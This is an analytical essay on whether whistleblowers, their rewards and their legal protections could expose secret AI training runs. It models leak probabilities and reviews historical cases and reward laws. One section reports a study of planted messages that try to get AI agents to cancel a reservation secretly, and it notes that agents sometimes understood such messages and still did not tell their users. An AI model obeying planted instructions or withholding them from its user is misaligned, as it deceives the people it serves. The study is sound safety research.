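Regulators could increase the number of people who know of a secret training run by showing employees what their company has declared. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff confidentially check the declarations about their own work. For an international ban on some AI research, Scher suggests having five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign statements that no banned research is active or planned. Either method would make it harder for a company to keep what its engineers know separate from what its lawyers know, though loyal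 staff might still lie.

Senior people are more likely to know about several parts of a secret training run. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), over 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and roughly 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives.

### The chance of at least one report

Suppose n people know about a violation, and each has probability p of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it in T years is (1 − p)^(nT), so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^(nT).

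If p is 0.5%, the chance of a report within a year is about 63% with 200 people and 10% with 20. A regulator who wants to stop the training has less than a year, however. Over a 96-day run, the chance with 200 people is only about 23%.

Nobody knows p for AI staff, but the record in finance suggests it could be well below 0.5%. Employees seem to expose only about 4% of corporate frauds. If 20 employees knew about a typical fraud and it lasted two years, p would be about 0.1% a year. The figure of 20 is a guess, and p would be somewhat higher if it included reports that nobody acted on, like Thakur's first email about Ranbaxy. But at 0.1%, even if 200 people knew, the chance that any of them would report within a year would be only 18%.

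The assumption that people decide independently is also doubtful. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody in the group would ever report, perhaps because they are all loyal to the company or all believe the same false assurance. Otherwise, each person has a 1% chance of reporting in a given year. The average p is still 0.5%, but the chance of a report from 200 people is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.99^200), or about 43%.

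| People who know | Independent, p = 0.1% | Independent, p = 0.5% | Even chance of total silence, otherwise p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 9% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | 50% |

The change hardly matters for 20 people. For 1,000 people it halves the chance of a report, because the 50% risk that everyone stays silent caps that chance at 50%, however many people know. Once a couple of hundred people know, their shared reasons for silence matter more than how many they are. Doubling the group from 200 to 400 would raise the chance of a report only from 43% to 49%, while cutting the risk of total silence from 50% to 25% would raise it to 65%.

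AI staff may have several such reasons. Many own shares in their company and would all lose money if a scandal lowered the price. They may also believe the world is safer if their company stays ahead of its rivals, and may have joined for that reason.

Volkswagen's engineers may not have acted independently either. If 40 employees had known about the cheating software for nine years, and each had an independent 0.5% chance per year of telling the authorities, the chance of at least one report would have been 84%. Nobody explained the software to American regulators until the regulators were already asking about it. This is weak evidence against independence, because it is unclear how many employees knew for how long, and there would be a 16% chance of no report even under these assumptions.

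In a small group, p itself may be lower. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that if only a few employees had access to the information, the audit that follows a report can reveal who probably made it. One of two testers has very little hope of staying anonymous, while one of 200 engineers has some. The company can also pick the members of a small group for their loyalty.

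The value of p also depends on what a person stands to gain or lose. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. If a highly defectible conspiracy has supposedly existed for years and nobody has betrayed it, that is some reason to doubt that it exists. If AI engineers would lose their careers by speaking, their silence is much weaker evidence that their company is obeying the law.

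### Estimates from exposed secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from real scandals. He wanted to show that theories such as a faked Moon landing are implausible because too many people would have had to keep the secret.

In his model, a group of N people produces leaks at a rate of φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N per year, and the chance that the secret has come out after t years is 1 − e^(−tφ). This gives nearly the same probabilities as the simpler formula for small groups but lower ones for large groups, because φ cannot exceed one leak per year. With 200 people and a p of 0.5%, the chance of exposure within a year is 47%, compared with 63% under the simpler formula.

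To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin was known to cure it. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI, after sending his superiors several hundred letters about it over five years. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated p from that.

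| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Using the lowest of these values, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. For ten years, the limit was about 1,250 people. With the same value, 200 people who knew about a hidden training run would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing it within a year. With the FBI value, the chance would be about 5%.

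These values of p are probably too low, because Grimes deliberately counted too many people. His figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the whole staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. Grimes also notes that the FBI had only 28 dedicated hair analysts, at least 26 of whom had given misleading testimony. Replacing his figure of 500 with 28 raises p from 0.025% to about 0.44%, although Whitehurst's complaints covered more than hair analysis.

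In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) also objects to these headcounts and points out a bias in the opposite direction. Grimes used only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that are still secret, and leaving them out makes p look higher than it is. Grimes acknowledged this possibility but thought his cautious choices outweighed it, which may be true but can't be checked.

Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, for example, while Snowden had to plan meticulously and take enormous risks. The philosopher M Dentith objects that none of the three whistleblowers had been part of the conspiracy he exposed. Hagen replies that they were still insiders at the institutions involved. For a hidden training run, n should therefore include people who might stumble on the violation as well as those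 who helped carry it out.

The original formula also failed for groups whose size changes. nmrqip (2016) pointed this out in the journal's comments section, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Under the formula, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as the conspirators died, which is impossible because nobody can undo a leak. Grimes (2016) fixed the formula in *Correction*, and his results for groups of constant size did not change. At an AI company, the number of people who know a secret may well grow, since those who leave still remember it and their replacements may learn it too.

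Even a perfect estimate of p would not show that a hidden training run must be discovered. Ross (2022) explains in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that such arguments can't rule out small groups that never need to recruit anyone else. Grimes himself thought secrets survive mainly because few people know them. Hagen, citing the philosopher David Coady, notes that a conspiracy can also succeed even if it is later exposed. An AI developer might need to hide a run only until the model was ready to use.

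### Secret weapons programs

Governments have kept much larger projects secret for much longer. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian Soviet agency founded in 1974, employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and led the largest known biological weapons program. Outsiders got one strong clue in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a center of Soviet military industry, but the Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat.

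Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist in the program, defected to Britain in 1989, 15 years after the agency's founding. He revealed that the program was ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Defectors sometimes lie, but a second senior scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed his account after defecting to the United States in 1992.

If 30,000 people had known about the weapons for all 15 years, a single defection would imply a p of about 0.0002%. If only a tenth of them knew, p would be about 0.002%. Both figures are far below 0.5%, but Soviet scientists faced much harsher punishment than AI engineers do and could not easily leave the country.

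Israel began building its nuclear research center near Dimona in 1958, and the reactor was running by about 1964. In 1986, more than 20 years after the reactor started, former technician Mordechai Vanunu gave details of the country's nuclear weapons program to the British press. Israeli agents lured him from Britain to Italy, drugged him and abducted him. After a secret trial, a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, nearly 12 of which he spent in solitary confinement. His colleagues almost certainly saw his treatment as a warning.

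Both men spoke only once they were abroad, and neither went to an official whose job was to enforce rules on the program. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a clearer case of secrets reaching the wrong people. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that the project employed tens of thousands of people and that spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union. Most of the spies acted from ideology. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, offered his help in 1944 because he thought the Soviet Union was the only country that could be trusted with the bomb. The project's leaders worried more about oversight by American politicians than about spies. A rival company or a foreign government might likewise learn of a hidden training run long before the regulator did.

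### Fewer human witnesses

Fewer people could know about a training run as AI systems take over more of the work. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any international ban takes effect. If automation cut the number of people who knew about a violation from 200 to 20, the chance of a report within a year would drop from 63% to 10% in the simple model with p = 0.5%. The remaining 20 would probably include the executives who ordered the violation, so the true chance could be lower still.

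Baker and colleagues expect AI companies to involve some people even if AI could do all the engineering. Companies would still have leaders, data centers would need construction and maintenance workers, and people might oversee how companies use their models. But a maintenance worker who replaces a broken chip doesn't know what it was computing, so these people would not fully replace the engineers as witnesses.

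Automation could also make some violations easier to prove, because software can record the instructions given to an AI agent, whereas an executive can give an engineer a spoken order that leaves no record. An investigator who obtained the agent's records might learn more from them than from an engineer's memory, if the company had not deleted them. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections.

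### AI agents as reporters

An AI agent that helps with an illegal training run could in principle report it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could remove this behavior or never train it in. Baker and colleagues reply that people would have to decide to do this, and any of them could report it. This is a fair point, but in that case the scheme depends on human whistleblowers again.

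Current AI agents often don't report wrongdoing unless asked to. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models simple simulated tasks, such as checking a reservation. The web page with the answer also contained a message for another AI. In the harmful versions, the message asked that AI to do something like cancel the reservation without permission and conceal the change.

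When the harmful message was in plain English and nobody had asked for reports, the models told the user about an incoming message in only 36 of 128 sessions, and 29 of these were sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 16 of the 128 sessions, the model made clear that the message was for another AI. That number rose to 127 when the user's request included the sentence "Tell me if you encounter messages addressed to other AI agents."

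The researchers also tried messages in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The same request raised the number of reports on harmful coded messages from zero to 70 out of 128. Some models didn't report a message because they failed to decode it or didn't finish the task. But in eleven sessions with plain-English messages, checks of the records found that the model had understood the message and still not told the user. The models rarely did what the harmful messages asked, so many of them behaved like an employee who refuses to join in a fraud but doesn't tell anyone about it.

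This experiment tested whether an agent warns its own user, which is easier than reporting the user to someone else. In a hidden training violation, the user might be the person breaking the law. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, which Guey and colleagues cite, studies the harder case of whether agents disclose misconduct to people outside the conversation. If agents report mainly when asked, as in Guey and colleagues' experiment, a regulator can't expect many reports from agents whose instructions come from the violator.

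Like engineers, agents may see a run without knowing that it is illegal. An agent that adjusts a training program cannot tell whether the company has notified the Commission, and its operator could give it a forged receipt. If developers made agents more willing to report on slight evidence, there would probably be more false reports too. Outsiders could plant false evidence for an agent to find, as Guey and colleagues did with their messages.

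Copies of the same model with the same instructions will often make the same decision, so the thousands of agents a company might use on a training run would not be thousands of independent witnesses. If one of them sees the evidence and doesn't report it, the others probably won't either.

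## Do cash rewards produce more reports, and how large would they have to be?

Regulators can't count on AI agents to report the people who run them, so they still need human whistleblowers, and paying them is one way to get more. The American record suggests that rewards bring in more reports, though the best estimate of the effect is fairly small. For AI, the harder problem is that a reward normally comes out of the penalty, and California's maximum penalty is less than many engineers could lose by reporting.

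### Who brings the case and who sets the reward

The SEC runs the best-known reward program. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it must pay 10% to 30% of the money it collects to people who volunteer original information that leads to more than $1 million in sanctions. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), important information and long hours spent helping investigators can raise the percentage, while waiting too long to report or taking part in the misconduct can lower it. In 2025 the SEC cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement. Since December 2020 it has started from 30% whenever that award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower.

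The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year, an average of about $1.25 million, and rejected claims from 275. Even a successful claim can pay nothing. One whistleblower explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses, but received no award because the SEC had collected no money in the case.

A qui tam whistleblower under the False Claims Act has to hire a lawyer and go to court. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) puts the whistleblower's share at 15% to 25% of the recovery if the Justice Department joins the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. The company can owe three times what it took, so the award can be large. But most cases stay secret for about two years while the department investigates, and litigation then takes more than another year on average. A false safety summary sent to California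 would also normally fall outside the Act, because it isn't a claim on federal money.

For ship crews, by contrast, a judge may give a sailor anything from nothing to half of the fine. This lets the judge avoid overpaying someone who did little, but sailors deciding whether to report can't know what they will earn, so the award gives them only a weak reason to risk their careers.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

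Companies facing qui tam suits have argued that the Constitution doesn't allow private people to enforce federal law for the government. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. It also sets rules for appointing federal officers, and no one appoints qui tam whistleblowers.

In a Florida case over alleged Medicare fraud, a trial judge accepted the argument about appointments. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the ruling on 1 September 2026 because a whistleblower who brings one case does not hold a continuing government position. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that every other appeals court to decide such a challenge has also rejected it. But the Eleventh Circuit sent the arguments about the president's powers back to the trial judge,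 and three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question. The Third Circuit heard another challenge in March, in an appeal against a $1.64 billion award, and that case has since gone to mediation.

Qui tam suits survive for now, although the government can end one it dislikes. Brook Jackson, who worked for a contractor on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, sued over their scientific integrity. The Justice Department first declined to join, then asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no merit, conflicted with public health policy and would be a burden to litigate. The Fifth Circuit agreed on 13 November 2026. Judge Willett (2026) wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that the claims "remain the Government's to control".

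A reward law for AI could avoid most of this dispute by following the SEC's design, in which the agency brings the case and the whistleblower only supplies information.

### What happened when courts made rewards more generous

Industries or places with rewards may differ from those without them in many other ways, as healthcare does from other industries in the comparison by Dyck and colleagues. Dey and colleagues avoided this problem by using three appeals court decisions that made qui tam suits more profitable in some parts of the United States but not others.

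In 1994, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Justice Department could influence a settlement only if it had joined the case, which left whistleblowers freer to bargain. In 2002, the Eighth Circuit decided that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint. In 2007, the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages. Using 5,138 suits filed from 1994 to 2012, Dey and colleagues compared the change in the courts affected by these rulings with the change elsewhere over the same period. This difference-in-differences design removes nationwide trends and lasting differences between courts.

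The affected courts received 6.9% more suits. Filings elsewhere did not fall, which suggests that whistleblowers were not just moving their cases to the more generous courts. Employees also did not become less likely to raise the problem inside the company before suing, although shipowners complain that rewards discourage this.

The extra suits seem to have had some merit. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer, and the share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. Dey and colleagues read the longer investigations as a sign of more valuable information. That is plausible, but more suits can also slow investigators down. Settlements are an imperfect measure of quality too, because a company that might owe more has a stronger reason to settle even a weak case.

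A 6.9% increase would barely change the odds of exposing a hidden training run. In the simple model, where 20 people know about a violation and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report would rise from 9.5% to 10.2%. However, the study measured the effect of increasing an existing reward, and introducing one where there was none could matter much more. Nobody has measured that effect for AI staff, but if a new reward tripled each person's chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would reach 26%.

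### Do rewards stop companies from breaking the law?

Rewards could also deter companies from breaking the law, which a count of tips wouldn't measure. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, the SEC collected almost $5 billion in sanctions and paid more than $1.1 billion to 214 whistleblowers in the first ten years of the Dodd-Frank program. Those totals don't show whether companies committed less fraud. Dey and colleagues cite several studies that found a deterrent effect, including Berger and Lee's study of financial misreporting.

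*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) estimates the dollar value of deterring fraud in Medicare, the American health insurance program for older and disabled people. It groups dozens of qui tam suits into four case studies by the kind of fraud alleged. In one, the makers of a spinal surgery kit had allegedly encouraged hospitals to keep patients overnight for a procedure that doctors could safely perform without a stay, so that Medicare would pay more.

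For each kind of fraud, Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. Ordinary comparisons would not work because spending on these treatments had often been rising unusually fast. He therefore looked for other kinds of care where spending had risen in a similar way, sometimes in different years, and shifted their spending data in time to line up with the suspect treatment. He then combined them into a weighted mix, called a synthetic control. The estimated saving is the gap between actual spending and the synthetic control after the first suit.

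Over five years, the savings came to $18.9 billion, about ten times the $1.9 billion in settlements. But nearly all of the savings came from one of the four case studies, on the "outlier payments" that Medicare makes to hospitals for very expensive patients. Some hospitals had obtained these payments by manipulating their cost figures. Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) quotes savings of $17.46 billion for this case. The other three together saved about $1.4 billion on settlements of just under $1 billion.

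Outlier payments were about $500 million a month when a whistleblower sued the hospital company Tenet in November 2002, and they then fell by more than half. A change in Medicare's rules may explain part of the fall, because the formula that hospitals had exploited applied only until 2004, but the lawsuit may have helped prompt that change. Leder-Luis also chose his cases from the largest settlements. He did not try to estimate what would have happened without a reward law, and the government might eventually have caught some of these frauds itself.

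Even so, the savings show that a suit against one company can change how others behave. Tenet settled for $788 million, but the fall in outlier payments was far too large to have come from Tenet alone. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so one well-publicized case might get the attention of all of them. However, researchers could measure the change in hospitals' behavior because Medicare's bills dropped when hospitals stopped inflating their costs, and they would have nothing similar to measure if a developer stopped falsifying safety tests.

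### Does money weaken the wish to do right?

Some people report wrongdoing because they think it is their duty. An offer of money might put them off, either because it makes the report feel like a sale or because colleagues would assume they did it for the cash. Economists call this crowding out.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* cites a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which concluded that rewards make people more likely to report but found conflicting evidence on whether they crowd out moral motives. Dey and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which internal auditors and business students were more willing to report when they stood to gain. These findings come from experiments, where participants don't have a career at stake, so they are better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

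The court decisions are useful evidence because the number of suits rose when rewards did. If larger rewards deterred some people, they attracted more people than they deterred.

Whistleblowers usually have mixed motives. At least 26 of the 30 in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and money played a role for eight. Only four of the 30 used a legal route that could have paid them, so the sample is weak evidence of how people would respond to a generous offer. A study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers by Kesselheim and colleagues is more useful because all of them had filed qui tam suits and could expect a share of any money recovered. They still said their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

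These motives probably reduce the size of the reward needed. An engineer who already wants to report may need only enough money to pay her mortgage while she looks for another job.

### How large should a reward be?

According to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office*, Givati's 2016 economic model supports larger rewards when the violator expects to gain more from breaking the law and when the whistleblower stands to lose more by reporting it.

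A person who cares only about money will report if the chance of winning a reward, multiplied by its size, is more than she expects to lose by reporting. A company that cares only about money will break the law if it gains more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company would gain $50 million by hiding a training run, and the penalty is $300 million. A chance of detection above one in six is enough to deter it. If the company would gain $100 million, the chance has to be above one in three, so the regulator needs more reports and may have to offer larger rewards to get them.

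*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* adds that the reward has to stay below the penalty to prevent collusion. If the penalty is $1 million and the reward is $1.5 million, the company and the whistleblower can arrange a violation, report it and share the extra $500,000.

If the reward is smaller than the penalty, the company can offer the employee more to keep quiet than the employee would get for reporting. A company that faces a $1 million fine saves money by paying anything up to $1 million for silence. If exposure would also cost it the $50 million gain, it can afford to pay far more. Hush money is risky because it creates another secret and usually another record, though a generous retention bonus would look less suspicious.

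### The sums for California and the EU

SB 53 offers no reward. If California copied the SEC's percentages, a whistleblower who exposed one violation would receive $100,000 to $300,000 even for the maximum penalty of $1 million. If it copied the SEC's rules in full, she would receive nothing, because those rules require sanctions of more than $1 million.

Dey and colleagues estimate that the average qui tam whistleblower can expect a reward of about $140,000, after accounting for the many suits that win nothing. They compare this with an income loss of up to $6,500 a year relative to similar colleagues at the same company. At that rate, the reward would cover more than 20 years of losses. However, they measured each person's income by the median income of their neighborhood, so someone who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would show no loss. The true losses may therefore be higher.

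AI engineers earn much more than the typical employee in those cases. At the extreme, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered several of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Altman was complaining about a competitor, and few people receive anything close to that amount, so a hypothetical example with a smaller figure is a better guide.

Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year and holds $2 million in shares that she will lose if she leaves. She reports a violation, loses her job, and spends a year out of work, about the average in Dey and colleagues' small sample of career histories. For the next nine years, she earns 8.6% less than before, the largest fall they found.

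- Lost pay in the first year: $500,000
- Lower pay over the next nine years: 9 × $43,000 = $387,000
- Lost shares: $2 million

The total is about $2.89 million. Fewer than 30% of the qui tam suits in the study ended in a settlement. If her chance of a reward is 30%, she needs a reward of about $9.6 million ($2.89 million ÷ 0.3) to break even on average. At the SEC's top rate of 30%, a reward that size would require a penalty of about $32 million, which is 32 times California's maximum.

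The table repeats the calculation for different penalties. EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. The last column multiplies the largest share by a 30% chance of success.

| Case | Maximum penalty | 10% share | 30% share | Average value of the 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | $90,000 |
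| Ten SB 53 violations | $10 million | $1 million | $3 million | $900,000 |
| EU, turnover of €500 million | €15 million | €1.5 million | €4.5 million | €1.35 million |
| EU, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €30 million | €90 million | €27 million |

If a euro is counted as a dollar, only the last row would compensate the engineer in full. A fine of about a ninth of the maximum the Commission can impose would be enough. But Dey and colleagues point out that the EU's whistleblower directive doesn't require member states to pay rewards.

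These figures are rough, and an engineer with strong moral reasons might report for much less. Someone who has left the company, or whose shares have vested, would have less to lose. Someone with a $100 million package would be nearly impossible to compensate. Even if the report were certain to succeed, a 30% share of the penalty would equal $100 million only if the penalty were $333 million.

California can't solve the problem by offering a larger percentage. A reward of $9.6 million would be more than nine times the penalty for one violation, so it would invite collusion. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* recommends sanctions large enough to outweigh what a company expects to gain, with a share of 10% to 30% for the whistleblower, or more if the sanctions are too small to make up for losing a lucrative career. For California, that would mean raising the penalties first.

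### Fixed awards and compensation for lost shares

A state could instead promise a fixed sum, such as $3 million, for any tip that officials confirm. An employee would know the amount in advance, and the state could pay it within months, without waiting for a penalty. She would also have no reason to delay her report in the hope that a larger violation would bring a larger reward.

A $3 million award would still exceed California's penalty for one violation. A large developer seems unlikely to stage a violation for a share of the difference, but two employees might be tempted to collude, with one falsifying a safety summary and the other reporting it. To discourage this, the state could refuse to pay anyone who caused the violation and require proof that the company's managers knew about it.

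The National Whistleblower Center's *Assessing Whistleblower Reward Incentives and Caps* (2018) argues that reward laws with upper limits "have universally failed". A fixed award is such a limit, since it does not grow with the size of the case. The center campaigns for whistleblowers, and its evidence comes largely from comparing the False Claims Act with a bank fraud law that differs from it in more than the limit on rewards. Still, a $3 million award would mean little to a senior researcher with $20 million in unvested shares, who might also have the best evidence.

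The state could also compensate each whistleblower for what she loses, for example by paying the value of the shares she forfeits, up to some maximum. This would cost less than offering everyone a reward large enough to tempt the highest-paid researcher. But officials would have to value shares that may have no market price, and choose a valuation date. If they chose a date after the report became public, the scandal might already have reduced their value.

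Paying a whistleblower for forfeited shares would not cover losses on shares she already owns. In the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, share prices fell by about 20% when the news came out. If the same happened at an AI company, an engineer with $5 million in vested shares would lose $1 million even if nobody retaliated against her. A training violation might move the price much less.

Either scheme would need its own source of funding. The SEC pays whistleblowers from a fund that it finances with the monetary sanctions it collects, and this fund held about $319 million at the end of September 2025. One or two SB 53 penalties a year would not sustain a comparable fund, so California would have to use taxes or charge developers a fee.

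### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

The closest thing to an AI reward law is a bill called the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the bill would pay people who report violations to the Commerce Department. Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* says the bill is modeled on the SEC's program and cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million.

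Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) contains the text the Senate passed. A whistleblower could receive 10% to 30% of the fine the government collects, with no $1 million minimum. The department "may" pay an award, whereas the SEC has to. Foreign citizens would qualify, which matters when the evidence is in a warehouse in Malaysia or Singapore. A person could report anonymously through a lawyer, but would have to submit the information under penalty of perjury and might have to give a name to collect the money.

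The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would then have to update the whistleblower every 90 days. It could bar people who repeatedly sent reports that were not credible. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 20 May 2026. A House committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The last action on the Senate's version was on 21 May, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), and no House vote has been reported since. If the House doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

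Supporters of cash rewards have a good example of why tips are useful. According to Lawfare, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reported an export violation only after the research firm TechInsights examined a chip from the Chinese company Huawei and found that TSMC appeared to have made it. By then, millions of chips had reached China.

The bill would not reward anyone for reporting a hidden training run, unless the run used smuggled chips. A legislature writing training rules could copy the bill's design, but it would need to change one provision. People who learn of a violation through compliance or internal audit work could normally claim a reward only after they had reported it inside the company and waited 120 days. They could skip the wait if the company was obstructing an investigation or if they had to act to prevent serious financial harm, but the bill has no exception for danger to life.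 A compliance officer who discovered an illegal 96-day training run on its first day would still be waiting when it finished.

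## What happens to people who report, and does protection help?

An engineer tempted by a reward also has to estimate what she might lose by reporting. Most whistleblowers studied say they suffered some retaliation, though many later found work as good as their old jobs. Laws against retaliation probably encourage reports, but few people who file complaints under the main American laws get a ruling in their favor, and the first investigation alone can take longer than a training run.

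### Thirty well-known cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* uses a random sample from two public lists of whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. Sixteen involved companies, and most of the rest involved government bodies.

Between 57% and 67% of the 30 people suffered retaliation. The study gives a range because some cases were unclear. The lower figure counts none of those cases as retaliation, and the higher figure counts all of them. Employers or colleagues harassed 27% to 37% of the whistleblowers, and employers unfairly dismissed 20% to 30%. At least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57%, made little or no difference to 23% to 40%, and helped 17% to 30%.

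At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, but at least a third also had a grudge. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% had gone outside it by their last report. At least two-thirds first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

At least 13 of the 30 had feared retaliation, 14 had faced social pressure and 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their report, but all of them reported anyway. Colleagues who knew about the same wrongdoing and kept quiet may well have been more afraid.

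The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded and became famous. This could make whistleblowing look safer than it is, because people whom officials ignore can lose their jobs and achieve nothing. The sample could also make whistleblowing look more dangerous than it is, because newspapers prefer stories about death threats to stories about employees who reported a problem and kept their jobs. With only 30 cases, it is hard to tell which bias is larger.

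### Drug company whistleblowers who won

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people whose qui tam suits had ended in settlements. Twenty-two had worked for the company they accused, and 16 of those became aware of the fraud through a new job or a promotion. The engineer who reported the *Caribbean Princess* was also newly hired. Long-serving colleagues may have stopped noticing practices that shocked a newcomer.

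All 26 whistleblowers said that the reward had not motivated them, and five said they had been afraid of taking the blame themselves. Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge that people have a reason to play down the money. But only six had set out to bring a qui tam suit. The others brought one after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because family or friends encouraged them.

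Eighteen of the 22 employees had first tried to solve the problem inside the company, and 18 said the company put pressure on them. Four said the company had tried to win them over, in some cases with a promotion or money, and one of them later said he "should have taken the bribe". Five employees lost their jobs, and five said they had been blackballed.

Half of the 26 whistleblowers had stress-related health problems, including panic attacks, insomnia and migraines. Six had divorces or other serious family trouble, and at least eight described devastating financial losses. The cases took an average of 4.9 years. The median payment was $3 million after tax and lawyers' fees, but most still thought it small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Only two of the 22 employees among them still worked in the drug industry. Even so, 22 of the 26 felt that what they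 had done was important.

All of these people won, but most qui tam whistleblowers don't. Someone whose suit fails may go through the same years of stress and get no money.

### A larger and less famous group

Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, studied up to 1,168 people who brought suits under the False Claims Act. Employees reported no retaliation in only 21% of cases. More than a third said they were fired, about 16% harassed, 10% threatened and 6% demoted. These figures come from the employees' own lawsuits, and the Act lets them claim damages for retaliation, so they had a reason to allege it. Companies opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases and tried to cover up the problem in 10%.

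Later careers look better. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, 52% moved to a job at least as good as the old one, 10% took a worse job and 21% became self-employed. About eight years after reporting, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they had lost, and 42% worked in a different industry. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile, so outcomes for whistleblowers as a whole are probably worse.

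Dey and colleagues therefore also checked public records. The whistleblowers had lower incomes than similar coworkers but were no more likely to go bankrupt, and the study found no meaningful increase in problems such as divorce. Most of the financial loss fell on ordinary employees rather than managers.

These outcomes are much milder than those in the drug industry interviews. The larger study is the better guide to what happens on average, while the interviews show how badly reporting can go. An engineer deciding whether to report may reasonably care about both, since she can't know in advance how her own case will turn out.

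### Does protection bring more reports?

*Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), a review of research on companies, describes robust evidence that people are less willing to report when they expect worse personal consequences. However, most of this research asks people what they intend to do, and intending to report is easier than actually reporting.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used real complaints to test whether fear of dismissal keeps employees from reporting. They looked at large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies with weak internal controls and poor relations with employees,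 where retaliation was more likely. This is good evidence that fear of retaliation explains the result, because a general change in the economy should have affected other companies too.

Unemployment benefits would make little difference to an AI employee who earns $500,000 a year, but the study suggests that covering more of a whistleblower's losses would lead to more reports.

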